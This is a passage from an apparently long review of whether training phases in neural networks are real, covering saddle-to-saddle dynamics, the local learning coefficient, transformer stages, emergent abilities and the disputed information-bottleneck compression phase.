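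Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and recent work extends it beyond linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, consider layers of interchangeable units, which may be neurons, attention heads or the filters of an image network. They prove that if a narrow network has a point where the slope is zero, every wider network of the same design has matching points where it computes the same thing. One can find such a point by adding a unit to the narrow network with the same input weights as an existing unit, then splitting the original unit's output between the two. The best one-unit solution therefore also exists in a hundred-unit network, usually as a saddle.

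They also prove that training preserves some simple arrangements of weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical and the network continues to behave as if it had one unit fewer. Paths along which such arrangements persist connect the saddles. A network that follows these paths passes through solutions that need one unit, then two, then three, so earlier phases are simpler in the precise sense that their solutions need fewer units.

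Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and connecting paths exist for a wide range of network designs, but they acknowledge that showing training follows these paths requires specific two-layer networks, very small learning steps and partly heuristic reasoning. In the linear case, suppose the initial weights have a typical size *ε* and the two strongest modes have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂. By the time the strongest mode has grown to ordinary size, the others have grown to around *ε* to the power 1 − *s*₂/*s*₁. With *ε* = 0.001 and strengths of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006, so the network is very close to a one-mode solution, but with strengths of 4 and 3.9 it is about 0.84, and the network never comes near one.

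In simplified attention layers, the same researchers trace the plateaus to differences in the initial weights instead of the data. Units that happen to start with slightly larger weights grow faster than the rest. The phases look alike on a loss curve, but the natural way to move them would be to change the initial weights in the attention layers and the data in the other network. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same designs can train smoothly, without plateaus, from other initial weights.

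The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, has a similar effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that Muon, a recent alternative to gradient descent, avoids these saddles. These effects are not evidence against the phases being real, just as the effect of pressure on boiling is not evidence against steam being real. They do mean that a phase is a property of a whole training set-up, so a claim that networks in general pass through a given phase when they learn a given task would need evidence from several set-ups.

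For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs cover mainly the start of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how networks with small initial weights leave the saddle at zero. (ReLU, the most common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero.) Along the best escape route, one pattern of weights dominates in the deeper layers. In layer *ℓ* it is at least *ℓ*^(1/4) times as strong as any other, or at least twice as strong in layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls it an open problem to establish saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training, especially in deeper networks.

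Some of the best evidence that the picture also holds for nonlinear networks comes from a prediction about separate skills. *Position* (2025) reports a model in which each skill follows an S-shaped curve like that of a mode, and skills that the data require more often are learned first. Researchers compared the model with a two-layer ReLU network learning a set of parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. They fitted the model to the first skill only, and it accurately described how the remaining skills emerged, which labels applied to the curves afterwards could not have done.

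### Singular learning theory

A second argument for real phases starts from singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. Sets of weights that predict the examples well gain probability. So do regions where many different sets work about equally well, because their probabilities add up.

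The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures this second advantage. Around a minimum of the loss, some volume of nearby weights has a loss that exceeds the minimum by no more than a small amount *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*, where *λ* is the LLC. Making *ε* ten times smaller reduces the volume to about a hundredth if *λ* = 2 and to about a hundred-millionth if *λ* = 8.

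When the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction, each weight contributes ½ to the LLC. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and one whose effect grows with the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼. A loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² therefore has an LLC of 3/2 at its minimum, and *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Multiplying the first loss by 100 makes it rise much more steeply but leaves the LLC at 3/2. The LLC behaves like a count of the weights that the solution uses, which is why researchers treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

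Watanabe's free energy formula combines accuracy and complexity. For a region of weights around a minimum with loss *L*, after *n* examples,

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*.

The region with the lowest *F* holds most of the probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 2, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 8. After 100 examples, *F* is about 59 for the simple solution and 77 for the complex one, so the simple one is far more probable. After 1,000 examples, the values are about 514 and 455, so the complex one is far more probable. The two values are equal when 0.1*n* = 6 ln *n*, near *n* = 350.

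The reversal is abrupt because the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−*F*). The odds go from about 68 to 1 for the simple solution at 300 examples to about 57 to 1 for the complex one at 400, although neither solution has changed and the formula contains only smooth functions. Physicists explain the melting of ice in much the same way, through two states whose free energies cross as the temperature rises. But the formula is an approximation for large *n*, and the version above omits smaller terms that can move the crossing point.

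Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call such a reversal a Bayesian phase transition. They distinguish it from a dynamical transition, in which ordinary training lingers near one point where the loss has zero slope and later near another. A Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples grows, and the probability can shift directly to a distant region of weights, whereas a dynamical transition happens over training steps, and a single set of weights has to pass through the values in between. This matters for training phases because the evidence for a "phase transition" in a language model is nearly always dynamical, while the exact theory concerns Bayesian transitions.

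### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues compared the two in a network small enough to analyse completely. The network is the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It is trained to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. Chen and colleagues most closely studied a version that compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two. Each of the six inputs then corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows tend to form regular polygons. If they form a hexagon, the network represents all six inputs, while a pentagon means that it represents five and ignores the sixth.

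The researchers proved that such polygons are points of zero slope and worked out exact values for several of them. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher LLC, 8.5. The LLC increases by 1.5 because the sixth arrow's two coordinates and one further weight could vary freely in the pentagon but must take exact values in the hexagon, and each of the three adds ½.

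With these numbers, the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 examples. Without the constant that reflects the learner's starting assumptions, the predicted switch would come at about 445. Chen and colleagues then drew sets of weights at random according to their Bayesian probabilities, for ten datasets at each size, and counted the polygons. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400, the sorting into polygons became unreliable and the comparison with theory was not very informative.

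They also trained the network in the usual way, with stochastic gradient descent. The loss again fell in steps, and at each plateau the arrows matched one of the polygons in the researchers' catalogue. Whenever the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped. A researcher could identify the phase by looking at the weights and seeing, for instance, a square give way to a pentagon, without having to judge the shape of a curve. Few other studies of training come so close to inspecting a phase directly.

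The link between the two kinds of transition is weaker. Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, a transition the theory had predicted well for the Bayesian learner. It may happen rarely, or a region of higher loss may block it. They started 30 runs near a four-sided arrangement to make transitions easier to observe, but only a minority had one.

They propose the converse, that whenever training moves between two arrangements, a Bayesian learner would also switch between them at some number of examples. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The free energies suggested such a switch for most of the moves they observed, but the analysis was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis is testable because a move that lowers both the loss and the complexity of the solution would generally have no Bayesian counterpart. But its fit to a network with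 six inputs only modestly supports claims about networks with millions of weights.

### Five stages in a small transformer

Nobody can list the points of zero slope in a language model's loss landscape. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model that matched those stages. If the LLC reflects how a network is organised, these pauses should mark where one reorganisation ends and the next begins.

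Measuring a volume in a space of millions of dimensions directly is out of the question, so they used a sampling method. Starting from a checkpoint's weights *w*\*, a program takes many small steps, each of which combines a pull towards lower loss, a pull back towards *w*\* and some random noise. The estimate is

*λ̂* = *nβ* × (average loss along the way − loss at *w*\*),

where *nβ* is a constant that the researchers choose. If many nearby settings work almost as well as *w*\*, the wandering weights find them easily, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. For their language model, the researchers ran 20 such walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with *nβ* set to 21.7. An increase of 26.4 in the estimate, like the one early in training, therefore means that the average loss along the walks moved about 1.2 further above the checkpoint's own loss.

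The model is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It has about 3 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and two layers of attention heads, without the other layers that transformers normally contain. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. The pauses in the LLC divided training into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model acquires |
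|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences; use of token position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

Separate measurements support the account of what the model learns in each of the first four stages. In LM1, the model's predictions approach the bigram statistics, which are the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training text, and come closest almost exactly when the stage ends. Setting the part of the network that encodes each token's position to zero raises the loss only from then on. In LM2, the model improves sharply on common sequences of three or four tokens.

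One mechanism forms during LM3 and LM4. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it, and in this model it relies on other heads that attend to the previous token. The previous-token heads strengthen over both stages, and the induction heads appear in LM4. The model then also gets better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

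The LLC is a single number describing the shape of the loss around the current weights. It contains no information about bigrams, positions or induction heads, yet its pauses divided the run at points where specific behaviours and components changed. For someone who thinks phases are real, this independence is the most important feature of the work, and Brainerd found that kind of independent measurement missing in Piaget. However, the researchers divided the run first and then searched for matching changes. Predicting the contents of each stage in advance would have been a stricter test, and without a comparison with randomly placed boundaries, we can't tell how often such a search would succeed by chance.

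Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, which used different seeds, but in three of the runs the same procedure split the last stage, LM5, in two. LM5 takes up about two-thirds of training and has no known content, so the only reason to call it a stage is that the LLC did not clearly pause during it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same model by some of the same researchers, used the stages as landmarks and found similar development in four seeds. It placed the end of LM3 at step 9,000 instead of 8,500 and the end of LM4 at step 17,500 instead of 17,000. It also described a structure for predicting spaces and line breaks, which the earlier work had not mentioned. Since Wang and colleagues took the stages from that work, their results show that the labels are useful but do not confirm the boundaries.

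The researchers acknowledge that their boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time scale, and how close to zero the slope of the LLC must be to count as a pause. Once someone has fixed these choices, the procedure runs without further judgement.

The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The program could therefore move downhill, and the estimate would then mean little. In practice, a strong enough pull back towards the checkpoint gives stable values. Hoogland and colleagues call the reason an open problem, but speculate that the weights may be at a point of zero slope in some landscape other than that of the loss. If they are right, the pauses in the LLC could still mark real configurations, but nobody has yet identified that landscape.

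The researchers also trained a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. The LLC again gave five stages in all five seeds, with very little variation. But older measures of the loss's shape, based on the Hessian (the table of its second derivatives), did not show three of the four boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the Hessian measures reflect mainly the few steepest directions, whereas the LLC is also sensitive to the many flat ones. This is a good reason to expect the two to differ, but it means the evidence for those three boundaries comes only from the LLC and whatever changes in behaviour and structure accompany them.

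In the regression model's third and fourth stages, the LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1 while the loss kept improving. The language model's LLC also fell slightly in LM3. Saddle-to-saddle theory describes networks that grow more complex with each phase, and the typical Bayesian transition also raises the LLC, so neither accounts for these stages. Many of the weights in the regression model's final layers shrink to zero during the decline, so its output comes to depend on only a few internal dimensions, which may help explain the lower LLC. There is no comparable explanation for LM3.

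These stages differ in kind from the plateaus of a deep linear network. A deep linear network changes little during a plateau, and the quick drop in loss afterwards is the transition. Hoogland and colleagues put their boundaries at the pauses, so each stage is a period of change. The model acquires its "common sequences" ability over all 5,600 steps of LM2 and has most of it only at the end. The LM2 results are therefore evidence that a distinct process was under way, but weaker evidence about whether the model was in a distinct state. Explaining an error at step 3,000 by saying that the model was "in LM2" identifies the process but not how far it had gone.

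Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave establishing a causal connection to future work. The LLC and the model's abilities might change together because one drives the other, or because both reflect the same changes in the weights. They present the two models as case studies and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages.

### Is an S-shaped curve a phase transition?

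Before the transformer results appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged the term "phase transition" for networks larger than toy models. Many such networks have S-shaped loss curves, Greenblatt wrote, but he knew of none with a clear phase transition in the physicist's sense, where the state with the lowest energy changes. He thought induction heads probably had a more ordinary explanation. When a skill needs several components and each is useless without the others, they all improve slowly at first and then quickly, because improving one increases the benefit of improving the others.

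Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the studies by Chen and by Hoogland, replied that the answer depends on which kind of transition Greenblatt had in mind. A Bayesian transition is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. A dynamical transition is a concept from dynamical systems theory, and requires only that training is strongly influenced first by one point of zero slope and then by another. Large models may show no visible plateau, but Murfet thought such points might still govern the path of training. He accepted that nobody had shown Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, though he was fairly confident that they exist.

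Greenblatt suggested, and Murfet agreed, that toy cases of learning with several components are clearly dynamical transitions. The equation for a single mode of a deep linear network describes the situation Greenblatt had in mind, in which two weights are useless without each other. It also describes a network leaving a saddle, since the gradient on both weights is zero when both are zero. In these cases the dependence between components creates the phase, so explaining an S-shaped curve by that dependence is no argument against the phase being real.

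They still differed over what one can conclude from a curve when the underlying mechanism is unknown. Greenblatt asked researchers to make clear whether "phase transition" means an S-shaped curve or something more exact, because the more exact claim needs more evidence. The request is reasonable because interdependent components can produce an S-shaped curve, but so can steady progress plotted on a logarithmic time axis. Real transitions can also be hidden when many small steps add up to a smooth curve. In the deep linear network and the toy model, researchers can settle the matter by comparing the weights with a known saddle or polygon. For the transformer, they have the LLC and a set of matching changes in behaviour and structure, but no known configuration to compare the weights with.

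## The view that phases are products of measurement

When researchers have no known configuration to compare a network's weights with, their evidence for a phase is usually a curve, and its shape depends on how they measured it. On the deflationary view, learning is as continuous as the small updates that produce it, and the boundaries come from the methods of measurement, such as rules for scoring answers, techniques for plotting millions of weights in two dimensions, and estimates of quantities nobody can calculate. Any of these can produce a convincing boundary when the underlying change is smooth.

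### Scoring rules

The best-known version of this argument concerns model size rather than training time. By 2022, researchers had reported many "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked almost completely and larger ones suddenly showed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored.

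Many of the tasks gave credit only for an exact match, in which every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of *L* tokens wholly right with probability *p*^*L*. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

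The score gains 11 percentage points as accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then another 80 points as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model during training. Suppose accuracy per token follows the learning curve used earlier, *A*(*t*) = *t*/(*t* + 3000), which rises fastest at step 0. The exact-match score for ten-token answers is then *A*(*t*)^10. It stays below 1% until about step 5,100, rises fastest at step 13,500 and reaches 50% near step 41,800. Someone who plotted only that score would see a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise, and might well call them two phases.

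A small test makes early progress even harder to see. At an accuracy of 0.5 per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 models, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that would have to change to make an answer right, and the sudden improvement became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

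The test of "is" against "are" resembles multiple-choice grading. On any one sentence, a tiny change in the two scores can turn a fail into a pass. Average accuracy over many sentences then rises faster the more alike the sentences are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a score as the probability that a continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model's log-odds of choosing the right verb rise by 1 every 1,000 steps and vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accuracy then climbs from 16% to 84% in 400 steps. If the standard deviation is 2, the same climb takes 4,000 steps. Testing on near-identical sentences can therefore make the same rate of learning look ten times as abrupt.

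Exact match may still be the right score for some purposes. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong, however small the edit distance, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastering the task. This is a good reason to report the jump, but it isn't evidence that the network reorganised itself when the jump occurred.

A more direct reply is that some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows models through training and, on two large multiple-choice tests, tracks the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Like accuracy, both improved markedly only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. But a continuous score can still distort a curve,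 even though it removes the flip from fail to pass. For example, *p*^10 is a continuous function of *p*, and the probability of an option is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's score for that option and its scores for the others.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition with different random seeds. It scores each model on sums of unfamiliar length by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which varies continuously if the token losses do. The models still fell into separate clusters, which is hard to attribute to a pass/fail threshold in the metric. The clusters show that runs end at different levels of performance, but not how suddenly each run reached its level.

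*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary growth, shifted together during training. This is some evidence that the shift is not an artefact of scoring, but it is weaker than it would be if the measures were unrelated, because a model that starts to produce new words will often change its average word length too.

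*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The measure divides the total improvement across models by the size of a typical improvement from one model to the next, and only 5 of the 39 main metrics showed possible emergence. The survey points out that models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this measure, too low to count, despite the leap from 20% to 90%. It also lists tasks on which it treats the jumps as real, including modular arithmetic.

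In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Because exact-match scoring can create jumps, a jump in a single all-or-nothing score does not count as evidence of a training phase. This does not show that learning is smooth, since averaging a score over many tokens can hide jumps.

### Turning points in a random walk

Another common way to look for phases is to plot the path of a network's weights during training, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the checkpoints differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. Plotted along the first two directions, a run often looks like a smooth curve with a clear bend. The bend can look like the moment when the network switched from one kind of learning to another.

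Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot looks like for a random walk, in which a point takes every step in a random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the point's position along component *k*, after *t* of *n* steps, is proportional to

cos(π*kt*/*n*),

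and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²*k*²) of the total variation. The first component accounts for about 61% and runs steadily from one extreme to the other. The second accounts for about 15%, turns around exactly halfway through the walk and comes back. The third turns at one-third and two-thirds. A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola with its tip at the halfway point.

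The bend appears because, in so many dimensions, each new step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After *n* steps of length 1, the two ends of the walk are about √*n* apart, and the halfway point is about √*n*/2 away from the straight line between them, which appears as a turn in a PCA plot.

The position of the turn depends on the length of the walk and doesn't mark any change in the walk itself. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the second component turns at step 500. If the same walk had stopped at step 600, the component would have turned at step 300. Researchers can check for this in a real run by discarding the last third of the checkpoints and repeating the analysis. If the boundary moves in proportion to the length of the run, it comes from the method. Researchers should also space the checkpoints evenly, because a part of the run with more checkpoints has more influence over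 the components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, which they trained for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, its path looked almost the same as a random walk's, though training isn't aimless, since the loss falls. The path did show extra movement along the first component, but a random walk with a steady drift would show that too. The same smooth bends appear with or without a change in what the network is learning, so a bend alone isn't evidence of a phase boundary.

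In the same work, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk inside a bowl, where each step includes a pull towards the centre that grows with distance. A walk that starts at the centre first spreads out almost as if the bowl were not there. It then wanders at a nearly fixed distance, where the pull balances the random steps. If the pull is 1% of the distance at each step, the change comes after roughly 50 steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe these as two distinct phases, even though every step follows the same rule. Anyone could detect the phases without PCA by measuring the distance from the centre. Deflationists therefore make a poor argument if they say that training has no phases because it consists of small, similar updates.

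### The compression phase

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks first fit their training data and then compress what they have learned. The compression phase is the best-documented case of a phase that is no longer widely accepted, even though researchers had described a boundary, a mechanism and a consequence for it.

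They based this on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their networks received 4,096 equally likely inputs, so identifying an input takes 12 bits. If a layer's internal state is enough to identify the input, the layer has 12 bits of information about it. If the state only narrows the input down to half of the possibilities, the layer has 1 bit. According to the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby had helped develop, a good layer keeps the information relevant to predicting the correct label and discards the rest.

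Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to answer a yes-or-no question about each input, and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. For a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input. This loss began at about the same time as the gradients changed, near epoch 350. Until then, the average gradient was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. Afterwards the variation was larger, and the weights diffused almost at random while the error stayed low. The researchers argued that this diffusion erased unneeded detail about the input, and that the resulting compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" (doing well on training examples but badly on new ones).

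The pattern recurred in 50 networks with different random weights and training samples, and two different kinds of measurement put the change at about the same time. But the information estimates depended on rounding. Each unit in the hidden layers applied a function called tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated two inputs as indistinguishable to a layer if both put each unit in the same bin. The network itself computes with the unrounded numbers, and two different inputs practically never produce exactly the same internal state. A layer's true information about the input would therefore stay at 12 bits throughout training, and without some such rounding there would be almost nothing to plot.

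Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, showed how the bins could create compression. They considered a single unit that receives a normally distributed input *x*, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and outputs tanh(*wx*). With 30 bins, the estimated information for different weights is:

| Weight *w* | Estimated information about *x* (bits) |
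|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.15 |

With a small weight, all the outputs lie near zero and share a few bins. With a medium weight, they spread over all 30. With a large weight, the unit saturates, so nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins. The estimate therefore rises and then falls as the weight grows, although one could always recover *x* exactly from the unrounded output. Weights typically grow during training, so this effect alone can make tanh networks seem to pass through a fitting phase and a compression phase.

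ReLU units have no upper limit, so unlike tanh units they do not saturate at both ends. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original network, the estimated information about the input rose and never fell in the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

They also tested whether random variation between batches causes compression, and whether compression helps networks do well on new examples. When they removed that variation by computing every update from the whole training set, tanh networks compressed much as before. The gradients changed from drift to diffusion even in networks that never compressed. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting. In one experiment, 30 inputs mattered for the answer and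 70 were noise. A linear network lost information about the noise while it was learning about the useful inputs, not in a later phase.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, a public website for reviewing papers, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, the pair accused the critics of estimating mutual information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network with both phases. The critics tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Other groups got conflicting results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, used bins that adapt to each network's outputs and found compression in some networks. Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not (one co-authored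 by Schwartz-Ziv), and nine with mixed results.

### From compression to clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, asked what the binned estimate had been measuring, since the true information could not fall. They confirmed that the estimate depended on the size of the bins. As they made the bins smaller, the curve flattened towards its maximum and the apparent compression disappeared.

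They then added a little random noise to every hidden unit's output while the network was running. The noise makes similar internal states truly hard to tell apart, so the information becomes a meaningful quantity that can fall. In the tanh network, it fell in some layers because the internal states for inputs with the same label had moved together into tight clusters, as plots of those states showed. Whether or not it fell in a given network, the information tracked how tightly the states clustered. The binned estimate also reflects clustering, since clustered states occupy fewer bins.

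Clustering also occurred in ordinary networks without noise. In an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, the distances between internal states showed that images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits. The binned estimate for whole layers did not detect this clustering and stayed almost constant, even with only two bins per unit. In another network, the same estimate had shown an impossible fall in information.

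Saturation is a common cause of clustering but not the only one. Goldfeld and colleagues also found clustering in a linear network and in a tiny example they built with leaky ReLU units, neither of which saturates. When they trained the tanh network with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing in a few directions, clustering and compression almost vanished, and accuracy on new examples was 98% instead of 97%. This is a single comparison, but it counts against the idea that networks need a compression phase to generalise.

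Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained networks whose units could output only 256 different values, so any information lost through rounding was lost in the network and not in the analysis. The output layer compressed in every experiment. On the original task, the last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, but the hidden layers of the ReLU network did not. They concluded that the first results were not artefacts of binning, and that Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks have no compression phase. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because the experiments show that similar compression can really happen in a network with coarse outputs, but the original networks had no such rounding, so their true information could not have fallen.

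The networks did learn the labels quickly, their gradients did become noisier relative to their average, and inputs with the same label often did cluster. But the reported loss of information in the original networks was not real. Later experiments also did not support the claims that random diffusion causes compression, that compression generally follows fitting, or that it explains why networks do well on new examples. The pattern had recurred over 50 runs despite the problem because every run used the same activation function and bins. The timing had also agreed, but gradients can change for reasons unrelated to compression at about the time a network begins to saturate.

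### How a label becomes a cause

The same episode shows how reification happens. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided a curve at its bend and wrote of the later part, "We call this phase the representation compression phase." In the same paper, they used the phase to explain both why networks avoid overfitting and why networks trained on only 5% of the inputs did overfit. Those trained on 5% lost information about the label during compression. Both claims could be true, since discarding detail might help when data are plentiful and hurt when they are scarce. But the phase explains little if it can account for either result and no one can say beforehand which to expect.

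Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby then extended the label to a larger network trained on handwritten digits, where they could not calculate the information and so had not measured compression. They saw the network's gradients change from drift to diffusion, and suggested that this was enough for the compression phase to occur. Saxe and colleagues later found the same change in the gradients without compression, also on handwritten digits. Even after the compression phase was disputed, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprinted a 2018 abstract that presents the two phases as a demonstrated result.

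Review articles can similarly make descriptive labels seem like real phases. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites one study in describing how language models learn new facts as a "distinct biphasic pattern". The circuits (connected components) that store and produce a fact change quickly until a "phase shift point" and slowly afterwards. Kendiukhov calls the first part a formation phase and describes the second as "dedicated to" optimisation. The study's other evidence may justify these names, but the change of speed doesn't, because any quantity that approaches a limit smoothly will change quickly at first and slowly later. Explaining the slow change by saying that the model has entered its optimisation phase would be circular in the way that Brainerd described.

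Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, illustrate an earlier step in this process, when researchers first divide curves into phases. They tracked two measures in a recurrent network: how similar the learned representations are across networks with different settings, and how well a representation predicts its own future. The first reached half of its total change by about epoch 8, and the second reached half of its rise by about epoch 40. They conclude in the abstract that networks acquire the two properties in "distinct phases of learning". The timing alone would not justify this, since both measures kept changing for most of the run. A control experiment supports it better. When the researchers scrambled the training targets, the early changes still occurred, but the second measure never recovered from its initial dip, so only the later rise depends on the task. This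 difference would exist even if nobody drew a boundary at a particular epoch.

Treating phases as real can mislead people who use them to decide when to test a model. In the example with ten-token answers, if an ability is dated to the step where the score reaches 50%, it appears at step 3,000 for single tokens and about step 41,800 for whole answers, although both dates come from the same learning curve. If the ability is dangerous, a developer who waited for the apparent jump before adding safeguards would be too late. At step 12,000, the model gets only 11% of the answers right, but a user who makes 20 attempts at a problem has about a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer if the attempts are independent.

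Kendiukhov proposes watching for early signs of unsafe behaviour during training and intervening before it develops. The idea is reasonable, but it depends on checking the right measure at the right time. A plan to inspect a model at the bend in a PCA plot would be useless, because the bend's position depends on when training eventually ends. If tests of generalisation were set to begin once compression starts, they might never begin for a ReLU network. Phase labels can also misdirect the design of training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that simpler algorithms could replace gradient descent during the diffusion phase, which took up most of training. If useful learning continues during that phase, the change could make the model less capable.

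### The realist's reply

A biased instrument can still be measuring something real. A thermometer that sticks at every fifth degree would show a warming room as a series of false steps, but the room would still be getting warmer. Instruments can also hide real boundaries, as the almost constant estimate for the digit classifier hid its clustering. Some phases do not depend on any disputed measure. In deep linear networks, theorists can derive the plateaus from the equations of training, and the random walk in a bowl has two phases under any measurement that includes its distance from the centre.

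This reply refutes the general claim that all phase boundaries come from the instruments, but it gives less support to a particular phase whose evidence has failed. Goldfeld and colleagues found that a real process, clustering, lay behind the compression phase, but it did not have the old phase's boundaries or importance. In one layer of their noisy tanh network, clustering began around epoch 80, well before the boundary near epoch 350 in the original experiments. In the network with the weight penalty, clustering hardly occurred, yet the network still learned the task. Networks may therefore cluster at different times, or not at all, while learning the same task. Anyone who wants to call clustering a phase of training would have to establish its timing, causes and effects again.

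## The view that phases are useful idealisations

Embryologists divide development into numbered stages and acknowledge that they chose the dividing lines partly by convention. Developmental biologists can still infer a good deal about an embryo from its stage, and they routinely use the stages in their work. Some phases of training might have the same status. Researchers could then use a phase without showing that its boundaries exist independently of their choices, but the phase would still have to be informative about the network.

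Philosophers call such a description an idealisation, meaning one that people deliberately make inaccurate for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* gives the example of drawings that show the inside of a cell as mostly empty, although biologists know it is crowded.

### How embryologists came to share a set of stages

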